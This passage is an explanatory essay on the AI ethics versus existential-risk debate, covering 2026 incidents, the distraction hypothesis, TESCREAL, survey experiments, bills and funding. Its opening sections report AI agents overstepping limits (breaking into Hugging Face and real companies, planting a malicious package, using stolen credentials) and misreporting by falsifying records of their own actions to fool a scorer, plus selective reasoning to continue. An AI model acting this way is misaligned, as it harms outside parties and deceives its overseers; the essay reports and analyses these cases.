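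At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied also showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsifications, all small. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The investigators had only six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, so OpenAI is not the only source for it.

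Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four smaller cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The model, Claude, was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The safeguards used in the public versions were off, as is usual in such tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded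 that it was a replica. It stopped when it worked out that the internet was real, although in most of Anthropic's reruns it kept going. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

### Careless companies or misaligned models

In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio blames the people at OpenAI, who switched off the safety mechanisms, set tasks with no solution and no way to quit, left a route to the internet open and did not watch what happened. Salvaggio argues that a company that trains a model to find exploits should expect it to find them. The "1,200 agents" were mostly one model running many times, so it's unsurprising that they came up with the same ideas. Salvaggio calls them a "stochastic flock", after the stochastic parrots of Bender and Gebru's paper, and worries that the word "rogue" hides the decisions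 people made.

Bender and Hanna recommend this essay, though its detailed argument is Salvaggio's own. They devoted an August episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, to mocking OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that the "Singularity", a point at which AI progress outruns human understanding, had already arrived. Bender and colleagues describe the episode as targeting talk of software "combusting into consciousness". Software can break into a company without being conscious, though they may well be right to reject such talk.

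Salvaggio's account covers many of the facts. Without the open connections, none of these tests would have harmed an outsider. OpenAI also managed the tests poorly. One of its teams had noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not grasp their significance, and the tests resumed. Salvaggio overstates only the lack of monitoring, since an OpenAI security alert exposed the agents eight days after they had got deep into Hugging Face. People who are not critics of existential risk research share Salvaggio's diagnosis. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that both companies were moving too fast "to do things well".

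In July Anthropic, too, had described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company changed its view after running experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident, after editing what it saw to make it clearer that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively to favour carrying on. The misconfiguration let Mythos 5 reach the internet, but it does not explain why the model discounted so many signs that it had done so.

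Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. When Anthropic recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face case, none of the released models attacked, but a variant that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. All the models faced the same security weakness and the same impossible task, so the difference in behaviour must come from the models. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because a model may recognise that it is in a simulation.

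Another case involved no misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026).

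The two explanations are compatible. Salvaggio describes how training rewards whatever text leads to a checkable answer, and alignment researchers explain misalignment in much the same way. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test system became more common during one of the training runs behind its internal model, and that training then reinforced them. People decided how to train the model, and it ended up doing things they had not wanted.

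Much of the remaining disagreement is about vocabulary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints a reply by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepts that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" but objects to Patel's language. Alan Woodward, an outside expert whom Scientific American consulted, likewise denied that the agent had been "running amok".

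Bender and Hanna's word "nonexistent" no longer fits the evidence for extinction, though "thin" is still fair. These systems were capable enough to break into companies and did so against their developers' intentions, a combination that Raji and her co-authors thought premature in 2022. But the agents were trying to get test scores, and people were able to shut them down. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in its own four cases.

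Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, takes the OpenAI case far more seriously, calling it a major warning shot and possibly the last on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, quotes Cotra's feeling that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra offers this as a personal view, and there is no scale for measuring it. Futrelle argues that one known incident probably means there are many more, as with cockroaches. Anthropic's first search missed a case, but its second, which covered about 481 million transcripts, found no others as severe.

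In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. That reason, which is close to the one Raji and her co-authors gave, will hold only while the models' capabilities remain limited.

### Present harms as a source of existential risk

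Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and existential risk, as Dori-Hacohen did in objecting to the pause letter. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that already documented effects of AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely, even without human-level AI. They take the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. For instance, a war between great powers might not end humanity, but it could push the countries involved to develop or use weapons that might.

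Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several such routes, through AI's effects on the balance of power and on the information people rely on. Rivalry over AI between the United States and China could make each less willing to cooperate and more likely to skimp on safety or build autonomous weapons. Technology companies can grow strong enough to resist the governments that should regulate them. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. AI surveillance gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. This matters because Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a lasting dystopia as well as extinction.

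If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, the ethicists' record of harm is evidence about existential risk, though not about the machine takeover that Bender and Hanna dismiss. Concentrated corporate power and synthetic media, two of the harms in the 2023 reply to the pause letter, would count as both present harms and contributors to existential risk. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis. They show that the routes to catastrophe are plausible without estimating how much any of them adds to the risk, and they largely leave aside the ways AI might reduce it.

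The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops a similar idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). The paper contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by one overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions interact and weaken a society's ability to recover until a further shock makes it collapse. If catastrophe happens the second way, the calculation with 800 incidents counts the wrong thing, because no single incident has to be catastrophic. The risk depends on whether damage builds up faster than institutions can repair it, and a repository that logs each incident separately is badly suited to measuring that.

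## Whether extinction talk draws attention away from present harms

Researchers use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the claim that talk of extinction draws attention and policy away from present harms. Whatever the break-ins of 2026 showed about loss of control, this claim needs its own evidence, because a real danger can still get more attention than it deserves. Talk of extinction could make the public care less about present harms, fill up the policy agenda, divert research money and talent, or help companies sell their products and write the rules that govern them. Each possibility needs a separate test, because a survey of newspaper readers can't show what a legislature has time for.

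### The charge in its recent form

Gebru's version of the argument is mostly about companies. In the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

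Bender worries more about what regulators spend their time on. On the day in November when Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that the money pouring into AI could influence officials and turn their discussions towards hypothetical dangers (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). Bender wants policy debates to focus on people who live near data centres or whose bosses say a machine can do their job.

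In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna also argue that "doomers" and "boosters" have more in common than they seem to, because both believe that powerful AI is inevitable. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru told Duran (2026) that the message behind such talk is that there will be a utopia if "we, the good guys" control the machine god and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

The emphasis on existing law matches what Raji and her co-authors recommended in 2022, but other critics of the industry doubt existing law is enough. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion to settle accusations by prosecutors in 47 states that it had deliberately designed addictive products it knew were harmful to children. Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who said "we cannot be relying on fines"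 after the harm has happened and called for rules that address the business model.

### The history behind the fear

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the shared belief to its origins, arguing that the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost anything a person can, is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a DAIR page introducing the paper, they accuse the movement to build AGI of harming marginalised groups and centralising power while using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

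TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to this summary, twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology, and the other six movements are closely tied to it through shared members, rich donors and a story in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. Prominent people who warn of doom still think the possible benefits justify building AGI. Because these people present AGI as a safety problem, companies can call themselves "AI safety" organisations while making unsafe products.

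Even if the history is entirely accurate, it can't settle whether AI could cause extinction, which has to be judged on current evidence. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to look for racial bias. A belief's origins can still help explain why people hold it on poor evidence, and they are a good reason to ask whose interests those people overlook.

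In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives, yet both expect AI to shape the future more than almost anything else. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who also share assumptions that would stand out to a medieval peasant. But many people accept one of the seven ideas the label covers without the rest, and Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years. Yudkowsky is also a counterexample to the half of the claim in *The AI Con* that concerns inevitability, since people who campaign to stop AI can hardly think it inevitable.

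One of Gebru and Torres's arguments doesn't depend on history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they say that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but nobody can properly test an "undefined" system like AGI for safety. People who fear losing control of AI could make the same argument.

### What headlines do to public concern

The most direct evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

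Three groups of participants read five headlines with their opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much impact it would have if it happened.

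The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate risks.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | p-value, adjusted for multiple tests |
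| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative. It comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment. The result did not recur in the larger third study, whose figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a big drop in concern is unlikely. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than these results support, but in the text Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no consistent evidence of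 distraction.

Participants in the third study rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact. At least in mid-2024, then, Americans were already more worried about the immediate harms that the ethicists want them to focus on.

Ratings are a weak test of distraction, though, because people can rate every risk as more worrying at once. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which comes closer to a real trade-off, but their published test uses the ratings. Reading five headlines in a survey is also very different from following years of news coverage. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that the experiments don't show what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which Gebru and Bender mostly complain about.

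### Summits, agencies and bills

Researchers based mainly at the Alan Turing Institute in London argue that governments have paid too little attention to documented harms. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms in them into 14 categories. They contrast this large literature with Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which they say gave priority to speculative catastrophes, and they call the difference a "visibility gap". The review shows that governments had plenty of research on harm to draw on. It is weaker evidence of what governments did with that research, because it maps the academic literature and doesn't measure how much attention either process gave each risk.

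Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think the worry that extinction talk distracts legislators from present harms is largely unfounded. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) They cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but he did so because he saw it as an obstacle to innovation, not because extinction seemed more urgent.

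Swoboda and colleagues excuse the British summit by comparing it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. This partly concedes the critics' point, since they say existential risk has taken over summit agendas, among other things. Phillips (2026) argues against the critics in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, but the essay gives them a better example when it mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute has shifted from evaluating ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. Phillips cites the institute to show that people outside the industry take the danger seriously, but the shift is also what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

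The three main American proposals of late 2026 are a more current test. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

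That liability rule might have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke in. It would probably do little for the victim of a deepfake, because the model that made it did what its user intended. Rules on advanced models would do nothing for Idaho's Medicaid recipients, because a faulty formula cut their allowances. The low pay of data workers is a different kind of problem. But none of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

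To show that the bills have displaced anything, the critics would need a reason to think Congress would otherwise be regulating, for example, biased hiring software. Its earlier record gives little reason to think so. Congress passed no general law on police use of face recognition between Robert Williams's arrest and the pause letter, when far fewer politicians were talking about extinction.

Some campaigners evidently think the two causes can help each other. In September 2026, consumer and civic groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause signed a letter to Senate leaders with the Future of Life Institute. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks for binding safety standards, independent audits and protection for state laws. The signatories cite both "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and products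 that endanger users. Their list of minimum demands still reflects an order of priority. They mention rules to protect children from chatbots only among other measures that deserve attention, and don't mention bias or labour.

### Money and researchers

There is much less evidence on funding and talent. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and that AI ethics organisations were still getting funding. Grunewald was writing in the same year as the pause letter, so he could have detected a sudden collapse but not a slow decline.

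Both AI safety and work on AI's present harms have continued to attract people and money. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese, writing on the forum LessWrong, estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them in technical research. A month later ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme on AI's effects on areas including work, education and democracy. These figures can't show which field is bigger, because one is a headcount and the other a funding pledge. But they make it hard to argue that fear of extinction has driven away the donors who care about present harms.

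The distraction hypothesis depends on what people would have done without the fear of extinction. A donor who gives to AI safety out of concern for the far future would probably not otherwise have paid for audits of hiring software. Researchers are easier to divert, because a student who is good at machine learning could work on either problem. Swoboda and colleagues concede a similar trade-off within the research, since removing bias and toxicity from training data makes sense as a priority for someone worried about present harms but might do nothing about existential risk.

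### Who gains from the fear

Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim about corporate advantage by asking whether the supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it leads anyone to neglect present harms. Hype certainly exists, and investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the speed of development that followed made more people afraid. More investment also doesn't have to lead to neglect of present harms, since some of it could pay for work on them.

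ChatGPT may well explain most of the boom, but the warnings could also have contributed. Swoboda and colleagues also note that industries such as tobacco and energy usually play down the dangers of their products. The comparison is imperfect because the risk of cancer doesn't make cigarettes seem more useful, whereas a warning that a model may become too powerful to control also advertises its power.

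Some people argue that companies would be foolish to frighten the public on purpose, since frightened people demand regulation. They cite the whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements with employees restricted them from warning regulators about safety risks. This is decent evidence that OpenAI did not welcome every kind of warning. But a company that doesn't want its employees to report specific risks can still benefit when its chief executive talks vaguely about future danger.

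Gebru's account of the companies' motives is hard to test. Speaking to Duran, Gebru linked the recent rhetoric to OpenAI and Anthropic's planned share sales and the defence contracts they wanted, but also said that they were "using it as an excuse not to IPO", meaning not to sell shares to the public. If the same talk can serve a company whether it sells shares or puts off selling them, we can't learn much from either outcome about why its executives talk that way.

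The regulatory capture charge has better support. Two days before Gebru's October interview, technology executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign safety standards that were only voluntary (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Later that month, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

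But Hashim also reports that AI safety advocates widely criticised the draft. The September letter calls for "the government, not AI companies" to set the standards. So Gebru and many of the people who fear extinction both oppose self-regulation, and the evidence of capture counts against the companies much more than against the fear of extinction.

Phillips makes a related reply in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Phillips grants that the industry has a history of hype and that predictions of doom have often failed, but points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf was real. Many of those raising the alarm are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, and it is hard to see how a company trying to build it would gain from that.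 Phillips argues that suspecting a warning is criti-hype is no substitute for looking at the evidence. This is a good answer to people who call the danger bogus, but a weaker one to those who worry about distraction, because activists have limited time and an evening spent at a meeting about superintelligence can't be spent at one about the local data centre.
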